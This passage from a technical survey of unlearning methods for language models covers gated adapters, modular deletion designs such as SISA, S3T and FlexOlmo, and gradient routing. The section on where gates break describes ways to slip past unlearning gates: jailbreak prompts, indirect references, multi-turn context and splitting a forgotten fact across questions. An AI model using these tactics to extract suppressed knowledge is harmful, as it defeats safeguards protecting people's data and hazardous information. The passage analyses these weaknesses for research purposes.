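Apart from rounding, merging the adapter does not change the model's output, so the merged model has the same overshoot and the same leaks under clever prompts. The merged matrix also acts as the original did on any input that A maps to zero. In the small case, (2, 1) is such an input, and it gives (4, 10) both before and after merging. A rank-16 adapter on a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers leaves a 4,080-dimensional space of such inputs.

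Merging an adapter into a model's weights does not change what the model computes. It therefore turns an architecture modification into a weight modification without bringing the model closer to one retrained without the forgotten data. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that BLADE's forgetting weakens when an attacker trains the model on the forgotten data again. Merging does not protect against this attack, since the attacker starts from an equivalent model.

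## Gates that decide when forgetting applies

An adapter that runs on every input also changes answers that have nothing to do with the forget set. With LoRA, a layer adds the extra term BAh to its output for every vector h. Refusal training makes the problem worse, since a model can lower its loss on the forget set by learning to refuse any question of the same general kind. A gate limits the damage by scaling the extra term:

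h′ = W₀h + g(x) BAh,

where g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input x. At 0 the layer does exactly what it did before unlearning, and at 1 the adapter acts in full.

*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a gate on LLaVA-7B, a model that takes in images as well as text. The model was trained in four batches to refuse questions about certain well-known subjects, such as films, animals and buildings. With a gate, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on the retained subjects of the first batch. Without one, it scored 0.51 after the first batch and 0.27 after the fourth. *ALTER* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss from an ordinary LoRA, which made Llama 3 8B forget most of WMDP's hazardous knowledge but cut its MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 39.6%.

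The results of Xiao and colleagues show that an ungated LoRA doesn't have to do this much harm. But the damage adds up over repeated deletion requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model loses some general ability with each request. It adds that unlearning for earlier requests partly erases what later ones target, so training at the usual strength goes too far.

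### O3: one adapter behind a detector

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents O3, a gated system for handling a stream of unlearning requests. O3 uses no retain set, because the gate is supposed to protect everything outside the forget set.

One LoRA of rank 8 serves all requests. For each new request, O3 trains it to answer the forgotten questions with "I don't know" or a random option, starting from the version that the previous request left behind. To keep the new training from interfering with the old, it adds a penalty:

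L = L_CE + λ ‖B_{t−1}ᵀ B_t‖², with λ = 0.1.

L_CE is the ordinary training loss on the replacement answers. B_{t−1} is the LoRA's B matrix after the previous request, and B_t is the same matrix during the current one (Gao and colleagues call this matrix A). The columns of B are the directions in which the adapter can change a layer's output, and the penalty sums the squared inner products between old and new columns. If the old column is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.6 and the penalty adds 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 to the loss. A new column of (0, 1) would add nothing because its inner product with the old column is 0.

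O3 keeps only the latest LoRA, so if the penalty made the new columns exactly perpendicular to the old ones, the adapter could no longer push outputs in the directions that handled the earlier request. λ therefore has to stay small. Results on CLINC150, a set of commands to a digital assistant, are consistent with this. Without the penalty, accuracy was 33.3% on the forgotten commands and 21.8% on the retained ones. It was 35.0% and 97.0% with λ at 0.1, and 51.2% and 98.5% with λ at 0.2. The 21.8% is also a reason to doubt the gate, which was running in all these tests and evidently let the adapter act on related commands.

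The detector is a separate text encoder, RoBERTa-large, with its own small LoRA for each request. It learns only what forgotten text looks like.

1. Training hides 15% of the tokens in each forgotten text and teaches the encoder to match the damaged text with its own original rather than with other texts.
2. For a new input, the detector computes two numbers at every layer of the encoder. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input lies from the average forgotten text, relative to how widely the forgotten texts spread in that direction. The cosine similarity measures how nearly the input's vector points the same way as that of the closest single forgotten text.
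3. The detector combines the two numbers into one score per layer. A one-class support vector machine, a standard tool for outlining a set of examples, has already fitted a sphere around the scores of the forgotten texts. The detector takes the input's distance d from the surface of that sphere.
4. A formula turns d into the weight w that scales the LoRA.

For the last step, O3 fits a curve to the distances of the forgotten texts. Let p be the share of the curve below d, and p′ the share below the mirror image of d on the other side of the median. Then

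w = σ(10 (1 − |p − p′|)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

An input at the median has p = p′ = 0.5 and a weight of almost exactly 1. At p = 0.95 and p′ = 0.05, the weight is about 0.73. Far outside the sphere, p is 1, p′ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The formula as printed therefore never gives a weight below 0.5, even for an unrelated input. Gao and colleagues add that detaching the LoRA makes more sense when the weight is low, so a working system also needs a cut-off. After several requests, O3 uses the largest weight that any of their detectors gives.

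Gao and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing gate, which loaded the LoRA only if d fell within the range seen for forgotten texts. On school science questions, the model forgot less with this gate than with gradual loading. Its accuracy on the forgotten subjects was 38.0% with the all-or-nothing gate and 9.3% with gradual loading, while accuracy on retained subjects hardly differed.

### O3 over repeated requests

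The main test on TOFU made Llama 2 7B forget 2, 10 and 20 authors in three successive requests. An answer counted as correct if its meaning, as measured by another encoder, was closer to the right answer than to any wrong one. In *Rotation Control Unlearning*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) later ran O3 themselves while testing a successor to it. The table also includes SOPO, which trains all the weights to refuse and, unlike O3, had a retain set.

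| Accuracy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors, original model | 85.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Forgotten authors, O3 | 12.5% | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| Forgotten authors, O3 as run by Zhang and colleagues | 15.6% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Forgotten authors, SOPO | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| Retained authors, O3 | 85.1% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Retained authors, SOPO | 83.7% | 81.5% | 80.2% |

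The original model scored 85.8% on the retained authors, so O3 lowered that score by less than one point. O3's advantage grew when Gao and colleagues split the ten authors into five requests of two. By the fifth request, SOPO's accuracy had risen to 54.2% on forgotten authors and fallen to 75.2% on retained ones, while O3 scored 17.0% and 85.2%.

It is less certain that O3 forgets what it should than that it preserves the rest. In the rerun, O3's accuracy on the forgotten authors after the second and third requests was about twice what it was in the original results, and roughly the same as SOPO's. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which could have biased the rerun, but the gap is large for the same model and benchmark. In O3's own results on CLINC150, accuracy on the forgotten commands was 50.5% after the second request.

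Zhang and colleagues blame the conversion of detector scores into LoRA weights, which takes a lot of trial and error to set. With their own adapter, low weights had no effect on science questions, and forgetting was complete by a weight of about 0.5. Their remedy switches the adapter off when the detector's score is below a cut-off, but this still needs tuning. The cut-off is 0.2 on TOFU and 10⁻⁸⁰ on the science questions.

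### Gating neurons token by token

O3 computes one weight for the whole input, while *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate inside the model and computes it separately for each token. The method, CRU, works on the last four transformer blocks. It runs the forget set through the model once and picks the neurons (here, single coordinates of the vector leaving a block) whose values vary most across the examples. At each of these blocks, a small network called a router uses each token's vector to compute a number between 0 and 1 for every chosen neuron. That number multiplies the neuron's value. Together, the routers have about 0.01% as many parameters as the base model, which stays frozen.

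Training looks only at the gates and never at the model's answers. With w_f for the average gate value on forgotten text and w_r for the average on retained text, the loss is

L = w_f + λ (w_r − 1)².

A router that could not distinguish forgotten text from retained text would have to use one value w for both. Setting the derivative 1 + 2λ(w − 1) to zero gives w = 1 − 1/(2λ), or 0.5 at the default λ of 1. On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, the measured average of w was 0.01 to 0.06 on forgotten text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retained text. The routers clearly distinguish the two, but they still weaken the chosen neurons by 15% to 21% on retained text.

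These results, for two TOFU authors with the top 5% of neurons gated, vary a lot between models. Forgetting is 1 minus the textual overlap with the right answer.

| Model | Forgetting, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04, 0.98 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.25, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.35 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.07, 0.39 | 0.41, 0.38 |

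The utility score does not reflect all of the harm. On Llama it rose slightly because probability scores on real authors improved, even though the overlap with the right answers about retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.59. Gating fewer neurons does not reliably reduce the harm. With only the top 1% gated, Phi's utility dropped to 0.08. Prenkaj and colleagues saw a similar pattern on another benchmark and attribute it to the router closing the remaining gates more strongly.

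They also tested CRU on RWKU, a benchmark of questions about real famous people. Under adversarial prompts, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.052, against 0.250 for the next-best method. This is evidence that CRU's suppression holds up well against that set of prompts. They conclude that "the knowledge is gone, not merely harder to reach". That is wrong, because the weights are frozen and the paper's appendix notes that deleting the routers restores the original model exactly.

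### Looking up names

In MLUBench, Li and colleagues train a separate refusal LoRA for each batch of forgetting requests. GLM-4V-Plus, an outside commercial model for images and text, names the person or thing each query is about. The system compares that name with its lists of forgotten subjects and, if it finds a match, switches on the LoRA for that batch. This resembles the classifiers that act on a prompt before the model runs, except that a match changes the model's computation instead of blocking the query.

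Adding a new LoRA leaves the old ones unchanged, so later batches do not damage earlier ones. Across the four batches, the system scored 0.95 to 1.00 on refusing questions about forgotten subjects and 0.88 to 0.94 on answering questions about retained ones, and these scores did not change as more batches were added. Methods that kept changing LLaVA's weights ended close to zero on both measures.

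GPT-4o graded the refusals, and an adapter trained to refuse will do well whenever the gate selects it, so these scores mostly measure the gate. Replacing GLM-4V-Plus with GPT-4o as the router lowered the refusal score for the third batch from 0.99 to 0.81. Two small open models averaged 97.1% and 98% routing accuracy, but their errors were concentrated in the second batch, where the score on retained subjects fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one and 0.73 with the other.

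If the router can't classify a query confidently, it outputs "None" and the query goes to the original model, which protects utility but can leak information that should be forgotten. The system must also keep a readable list of everything people have asked it to forget. O3 needs a record too, since its detector compares each input with vectors computed from the forgotten texts.

### Routing by uncertainty

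ALTER's gate measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities rather than detecting forgotten content. Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when many tokens are plausible. For example, ordinary (Shannon) entropy is 0.33 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 2.30 for ten equally likely tokens. ALTER uses a generalisation called Tsallis entropy, with a threshold of 1.2.

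ALTER is based on the idea that connecting words such as "however" tend to have higher entropy than names and facts. Its LoRA has one shared A matrix and several B matrices, which specialise in different parts of the forget set or in retained knowledge. Tokens above the entropy threshold use A and a blend of three B matrices, while tokens below it use only the B matrix with the highest routing weight.

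In the printed formula, the routing weights depend only on entropy, so two tokens with equal entropy take the same route whatever their subject. Confident answers about the capital of France and about a pathogen, for example, both have low entropy. Any separation between harmless and hazardous facts has to come from how the matrices were trained.

Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests that the split into several B matrices accounts for most of the improvement in MMLU accuracy over plain LoRA. On Llama 3 8B, plain LoRA left MMLU accuracy at 39.6%, the split alone raised it to 55.3%, and adding entropy routing raised it to 57.8%. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 25.7% with the split and 24.4% with the routing added, both close to guessing.

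### Misses and false alarms

When a gate tries to recognise forgotten content, small error rates can be misleading if few queries concern that content. Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 1,000 concern forgotten content. If its gate misses 3% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 970 queries correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 91% of the flagged queries will have nothing to do with the forgotten content.

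| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries on forgotten content | 970 | 30 |
| 999,000 other queries | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The gate misses 30 queries about the forgotten material and flags 9,990 unrelated ones. Only 970 of the 10,960 flagged queries, or about 9%, are true hits. If the adapter refuses whenever the gate selects it, more than 90% of refusals go to people who asked about something else.

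A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses. If cutting false alarms to 0.1% raised misses to 10%, the service would make 999 needless interventions and leak 100 times. The better threshold depends on the content, because one leaked home address can matter more than a hundred leaked plot summaries.

People asking about subjects similar to a forgotten one will also see most of the needless refusals, because false alarms are more common on those questions. O3's detector ranked a random forgotten question above a random question about general world facts more than 99% of the time, but above a question about a retained TOFU author only 92.5% to 97.8% of the time.

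Misses matter more when someone is trying to cause them. If a person tries 50 wordings, each with an independent 3% chance of getting past the gate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Where gates break

Most of the tests above use direct questions, rewordings, misspellings or jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model to ignore its restrictions). The gates handle these fairly well. Swapping characters in the questions lowered O3's detection score by less than one point, and the MLUBench gate kept its refusal score at 0.95 or higher under jailbreak prompts. Indirect references are harder to detect. If the list of forgotten subjects contains *Titanic*, a question about James Cameron's 1997 film gets through unless the router links the description to the title. In a long conversation,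 the question may be only "who directed it?", and the film may have been named many messages earlier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a small encoder such as RoBERTa cannot extract this kind of context from long inputs, and suggest using the language model itself as the detector. CRU already reads the model's internal vectors, so it might catch any reference that the model has resolved by the last few blocks.

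Someone can also spread a fact over several questions. Suppose the forgotten fact is that a certain novelist was treated at a certain clinic. One question asks which illness the hero of the novelist's most autobiographical book has, and another asks which clinic in a particular town treats that illness. Neither question resembles the forgotten text, and a gate that scores each query separately scores the second without using the first. A retrained model might also answer both questions if the retain set covers them, so the gate has failed only if an answer draws on the forgotten text itself.

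Additional unlearning requests increase the gate's computation and can cause more false alarms, even though they don't harm the model itself. O3 runs a detector for every past request and uses the highest weight. If each detector independently raised a false alarm on 1% of unrelated queries, ten would flag 9.6% of them and a hundred would flag 63%. The true figures would be lower because detectors for similar requests would make many of the same mistakes. O3's retained accuracy hardly changed over five requests, but that doesn't show what would happen with five thousand. Gao and colleagues put O3's extra computation at 5.6% of the language model's own, nearly all of it from detection. If that figure covers one detector, a hundred would need more than five times as much computation as the language model. Prenkaj and colleagues leave handling multiple requests with CRU to future work.

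The only guarantee in a gated system is that when the gate of a detachable adapter is fully off, the model's output is exactly the original one, even if that output contains what it was supposed to forget. How often the gate is off when it should be on has to be estimated from tests. Suppose a gate catches all 40 questions in TOFU's two-author task. A gate with a true miss rate of 7% would still do this about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes about 300 questions without a single miss. The bound applies only to queries drawn from the same source as the test questions, and someone trying to get past the gate will choose different ones.

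## Modules trained separately so that they can be deleted

A gate leaves the forgotten material in the weights and has to catch every query about it. A developer who expects deletion requests can instead train the model so that only particular parts of it learn from data that people may withdraw. Deleting one of those parts removes whatever it learned. This is exact unlearning if nothing else in the model learned from the withdrawn data, and most of the difficulty is in ensuring that.

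### Shards, slices and checkpoints

The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested on classifiers in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The provider divides the training data into S shards and trains a model on each in isolation. The models label a new input by majority vote. To delete a record, the provider removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model, which takes about 1/S of the work of retraining them all.

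Slices save a little more. The provider divides each shard into R slices, trains on the first, saves the weights as a checkpoint, adds the second slice, trains on both, and so on. If the deleted record was in slice 3, the checkpoint saved after slice 2 owes nothing to it, and retraining can resume from there. But the late stages use most of the shard's data, and nearly every deletion means repeating them. As a share of the cost of training the shard's model, the expected cost of one deletion is

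2/3 + 1/(3R),

which is 0.75 for four slices and never falls below two-thirds.

Sharding saves less retraining when requests arrive in batches. If K requests fall randomly across S shards, the provider has to retrain on roughly 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K of the data. With 20 shards, that is 5% for one request, 34% for eight and 95% for sixty. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards. Using more shards would help, but each model would learn from less data.

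The gain in speed and the loss of accuracy depend on the task. With 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight deletion requests on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of image, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the model's top five guesses included the right label 19 percentage points less often. The loss was much smaller when training started from a network already trained on public images. In a test of this with 100 categories and ten shards, the model's top guess was right about four percentage points less often.

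### One adapter per shard

Storing a full checkpoint of a large language model for every slice of every shard quickly becomes impractical. Five shards of 16 slices each would need 80 copies. In *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022) therefore kept a single frozen copy of BERT, an older Google model suited to classifying text, and trained a small adapter for each shard. Beyond that copy, the provider has to store and retrain only the adapters, which have 1% to 5% as many parameters as BERT. Unlike the adapters described earlier, which are trained to hide information in the frozen model, these store what was learned from the deletable data.

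This version, SISA-A, gave the following results with five shards:

| Task | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, SISA-A | Retraining, one model | Retraining, SISA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93% | 92% | 1,580 seconds | 147 seconds |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 82% | 80% | 1,750 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 75% | 70% | 1,868 seconds | 145 seconds |

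Retraining was 11 to 13 times faster, not the 100 times reported in the paper's abstract. Even this is probably a best case, because by the batch formula, 16 random requests arriving together would affect 97% of the data in five shards, so little retraining would be avoided. A provider who knows which customers are likely to leave can reduce retraining by putting their records in the last slices, where a deletion requires the least. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues simulated this, retraining time stayed flat as requests accumulated.

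They also tried training only a final layer for each shard, which takes even less compute, but accuracy was 20 to 30 points lower than with adapters. They conclude that the approach cannot extend to models that generate text, because it relies on combining votes. That seems too pessimistic, since a provider could average the next-token probabilities of the shards' models, although it would have to run every model for every token.

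### S3T: switching off layers instead of retraining

SISA still requires retraining after each request, and a provider may not want to take a model out of service for that. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T, a method that does the extra work before launch. S3T keeps the shards but assigns the slices of each shard to different layers of one model. With five slices, training goes as follows.

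1. The provider trains a LoRA adapter in the model's final layer on slice 1, with the LoRA adapters in all the other layers switched off.
2. The provider freezes that adapter and trains one in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2.
3. The process continues downwards until the fifth adapter has learned from all five slices.

The adapter in layer 3, counting from the top, depends only on slices 1 to 3. If someone withdraws a record in slice 3, the provider sets the adapters in layers 3, 4 and 5 to zero, because they were trained on that record. The adapters in layers 1 and 2 were finished before slice 3 came into use, so they keep working unchanged. No retraining is needed, and one stored model replaces SISA's five checkpoints.

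The cost of a deletion depends heavily on where the record happens to be. Losing slice 5 switches off one adapter, but losing slice 1 switches off all five. The provider therefore trains several versions of the model with the slices in different orders. The simplest choice is to rotate them, as in this example with four slices:

| Order of training | Usable slices after a deletion from slice 1 | After another from slice 2 |
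|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

The provider first switches to the version in the bottom row, then to the one above it. Because every slice comes last in one of the rotations, the provider never loses more than one slice in the first deletion. With a single order, it would lose 2.5 of the four slices on average.

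Rotations also postpone the day when the provider has to start again. With one order, a shard becomes useless as soon as someone deletes a record from its first slice. With all four rotations, it stays useful until deletions have hit all four slices. If each request falls on a random slice, the expected wait until every shard is useless is

n (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

where n is the total number of slices and k is the number that deletions have to hit. Five shards of four slices would last about 46 requests with one order (k = 5) and 72 with four (k = 20). In an experiment of this size on image classification, SISA without retraining gave out after about 40. Training all 24 possible orders would not lengthen the wait, though it would improve the chance of having a good version left.

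Across 1,000 deletion requests on the same kind of task, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to handle the deletions, and full retraining after every request took 25 times as long as S3T. However, S3T requires the provider to fine-tune the model once for every order before launch.

Training layer by layer did little harm to accuracy. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers. On MMLU, the smallest, Llama 2 7B, scored 43.6% with S3T and 43.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the two larger models also came within half a point. One of the bigger gaps was on a test of truthfulness, where Llama 2 7B scored 43.0% with S3T and 46.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. But these results are almost no help in predicting how much accuracy a language model would lose through deletions. Llama 2 7B scored 41.3% on MMLU before any fine-tuning,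 so switching off every adapter would lower its score by only about two points, and fine-tuning lowered Llama 3 8B's score. The experiments that tracked accuracy as deletion requests came in used image classifiers.

### FlexOlmo: one expert per data owner

SISA-A and S3T cover comparatively small fine-tuning sets. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to datasets large enough for pretraining, each held by an owner who may not want to share it. In a mixture-of-experts model like FlexOlmo, each transformer block has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Normally a developer trains the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo avoids this joint training in five steps.

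1. The developers train a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, then freeze it.
2. Each data owner builds a model with two experts in every block. One is the frozen public network. The other starts as a copy of it and learns from the owner's data, while the attention layers stay frozen. Since every owner's expert learns to work beside the same public one, experts that have never met should still work together.
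3. The owner also trains a vector rᵢ that measures how well a token suits the new expert. It starts as the average of vectors computed from the owner's documents.
4. The developers place all the experts side by side and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix W. For a token with vector x, the router's scores are Wx, and the experts with the highest scores process the token.
5. To withdraw a dataset, the developers drop its expert and its row.

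Suppose two experts run for each token, and the scores for one token are 2 for the news expert, 1 for the public expert and 0.9 for the code expert. If the softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into shares, covers only the two experts that run, the news expert gets 73% of the weight and the public expert gets 27%. Deleting the news row does not change the other two scores, because each comes from its own row. The public expert now gets 52% of the weight and the code expert gets 48%, without any retraining.

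Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, with news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. These are its average scores on 31 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 |
| Separate models with averaged predictions | 47.6 |
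| FlexOlmo, experts merged without further training | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo with a tuned router | 52.4 |

These averages give a 24% improvement over the public model, although the abstract reports 41%. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. So keeping the datasets separate didn't hurt performance for the same amount of computation, but a developer who could pool the data and use more computation would get a better model.

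In the one case of opting out that Shi and colleagues report, dropping the news expert lowered the score for writing news and hardly affected other tasks. But an owner can withdraw only a whole dataset this way. Removing one article from the news set would mean retraining the news expert, unless the owner had also divided the set into shards.

The tuned router in the last row of the table weakens the guarantee. To tune it, each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private ones, and the developers then adjust all the router's rows together on those documents. The private data therefore influences which documents the other rows learn from, and those rows adapt to an expert that may later be removed. After an opt-out, the remaining rows still carry a faint trace of the withdrawn dataset. Unlearning is exact only in the version that scores 51.3, or if the developers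 tune the router afresh after each opt-out, which is practical at 5 billion tokens. The trace is unlikely to expose anyone's text, but it would matter to a lawyer who had promised complete removal.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could extract an owner's text from the model. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and sampled ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the documents but could complete some predictable passages. Dropping the expert should therefore reduce the rate to about 0.1%. Some of the data can be extracted while the expert is in use, so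 Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive text to train with differential privacy.

### Routing gradients to a removable region

All these designs require someone to sort the data correctly before training, which is hard for a subject such as virology that appears in textbooks, news reports and forum posts. Another approach is to train one model on everything but steer what it learns about the subject into a region that the developer can delete.

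*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking gradients, the values that determine how training changes each weight. When the model trains on text about the chosen subject, the mask blocks some or all of the changes outside the reserved region. The model trains on other text as usual. After training, the developer deletes the region and repairs the damage with a short round of training on ordinary text.

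The method is attractive because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved region has learned features of the subject, those features also help to predict related text that is unlabelled. The model makes smaller errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject from it. Cloud and colleagues tested the method by trying to make a small model trained on children's stories forget those about forests and trees. When some of these stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the subject than training without the labelled ones, but it also did more harm to the model's performance on other stories. With perfect labels, training without the forest stories was the most resistant to retraining.

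The results of the largest test are weaker than the paper suggests. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed just 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from the WMDP benchmark and by 1.94 on general educational text, so the damage was not yet specific to biology. They then repaired the model and trained it on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge would return. After this, the loss was still 0.182 higher on biology and 0.032 higher on general text than before the deletion. This means the probability the model assigned to the correct next token was about 17% lower on biology and 3% lower on general text (using geometric averages). The removal was selective and went beyond the 20 routed tokens, but most of the knowledge could evidently still be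 recovered.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improve on this with selective gradient masking. It treats text differently according to its label:

| Text | What takes part in the prediction | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | The whole model | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as safe to keep | The model without the reserved weights | Only the other weights |
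| Unlabelled | The whole model | All the weights |

The middle row trains the model to work without the region that will be deleted. Setting the reserved weights to zero then deletes that region.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaked into the weights that are not deleted. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to forget, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage stayed at 2% or less when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But the measure is an average over the whole language, and 965,000 tokens is several novels' worth of text, so a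 model with low leakage could still have memorised a particular document.

In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on biology articles and counted how many tokens it took to match a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
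| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

This is much stronger evidence of removal than a low test score, because knowledge that is only hidden tends to come back quickly, as it did with RMU. Selective gradient masking matched the strictest filter while keeping more of what the model knew about medicine and chemistry. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Part of its resistance may come from its slightly weaker general ability, because in the later stages of retraining it behaved much like a filtered model whose training was stopped early at the same level of ability. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues call the results a proof of concept.

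The case for routing rests on labels being unreliable, and newer work weakens it. *DETER* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford (2026) that filtering out individual tokens during pretraining still works with noisy labels, given enough computation. *DETER* itself interrupts pretraining with periodic updates that suppress the target knowledge throughout the network, to test whether this makes the knowledge harder to acquire later. This may prove useful against misuse, but the method doesn't reserve a region of the network that can be deleted.

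### Why deleting the region falls short of never having trained on the text

Even with perfect labels, a routed model after deletion differs from a model never trained on the deleted text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) prove this for a simple two-layer network in *Memorization Sinks*. For example, suppose a prediction is the sum of g, from the ordinary weights, and m, from the reserved weights, and that training on the text to be forgotten has raised m to 0.3. Training on other text, for which the right answer is 1, then raises g only to 0.7, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Deleting m leaves a prediction of 0.7, whereas a model trained only on the other text would have predicted 1.

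The forgotten text has thus changed g, even though g never received a gradient from it, because m took part in the prediction. Selective gradient masking prevents this on text labelled as safe, but in the Wikipedia test only a tenth of the non-biology text had that label. Extending the label to everything would bring back the original problem. Absorption works only if the reserved region helps to predict unlabelled text, but the rest of the model then adapts to that region. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design with two separate experts, one for each kind of text. Only one expert ran at a time, so there was no absorption, and the design failed unless every story had the right label.

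Ghosal and colleagues also found that when they routed repeated passages into reserved neurons, the model learned general language more slowly. Removing those neurons did more damage the longer the model had trained. Their alternative, memorisation sinks, targets passages that a model learns word for word because they occur many times in the training data.

In the basic version, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward network are shared and always active. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each passage has an identifier that switches on the same subset of sinks every time the passage comes up, and training on the passage updates all the active neurons. Between repetitions, training on other texts partly overwrites what the shared neurons have memorised. It changes the passage's sinks much less, because most of them are off for any other given text. The exact wording therefore builds up in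 the sinks, while general lessons, which many texts reinforce, build up in the shared neurons.

Removing the sinks removes much of the memorisation, but not all of it. In a small test with 100 stories repeated 128 times each, an ordinary model ended with a loss near zero on them. When Ghosal and colleagues removed the sinks from their model, its loss rose to about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised the stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, without worsening performance on new text. By this measure, up to half of the memorisation was in the shared neurons. The method still worked when up to 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when half were.

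Sinks also cannot yet handle individual deletion requests. There are far fewer sinks than passages, so each sink serves many passages, and Ghosal and colleagues always removed all the sinks at once. They had not yet tested whether a determined attacker could extract what was left.

### What has to hold for deletion to be exact

Deleting a module removes a text's influence completely only if none of the remaining weights were trained on the text or alongside a module that was. Anything else that remains, such as a router or a rule for combining votes, must also be independent of the text. SISA, S3T, and FlexOlmo with an untuned router all meet these conditions. In S3T, however, when the provider switches off the adapters for a slice, other people's records in that slice also stop contributing, so the model differs from the one that retraining on all the remaining data would have produced.

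These conditions concern records in particular places, but text on the internet is usually copied to several places. If five copies of a letter are spread at random over 20 shards, they occupy 4.5 shards on average. A provider who finds only one copy leaves the others in use, and one who finds all five has to retrain nearly a quarter of the system. A widely reported fact would be in every shard. FlexOlmo's news set shows how easily copies can be missed. Shi and colleagues took it from the same web crawl as the public data, using a classifier to decide which pages were news. Any article that the classifier missed went into the public model. Dropping the news expert does not remove those articles, or articles quoted in Reddit posts.

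The shared base model is a larger gap, because Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that deletion requests concern only the private data used for fine-tuning. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that adapts Llama to its own records, which were presumably never on the web. But the guarantee doesn't help a novelist whose books were in Llama's pretraining data.

A subtler problem arises when people decide what to delete after seeing the model's answers. If customers withdraw their records only when the model seems to know about them, the records that remain depend on what the earlier model learned, including what it learned from records that are now gone. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee covers only deletion requests that don't depend on the model. It extends the guarantee to requests that do, using a more elaborate construction in which the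 provider draws the shards independently of one another.

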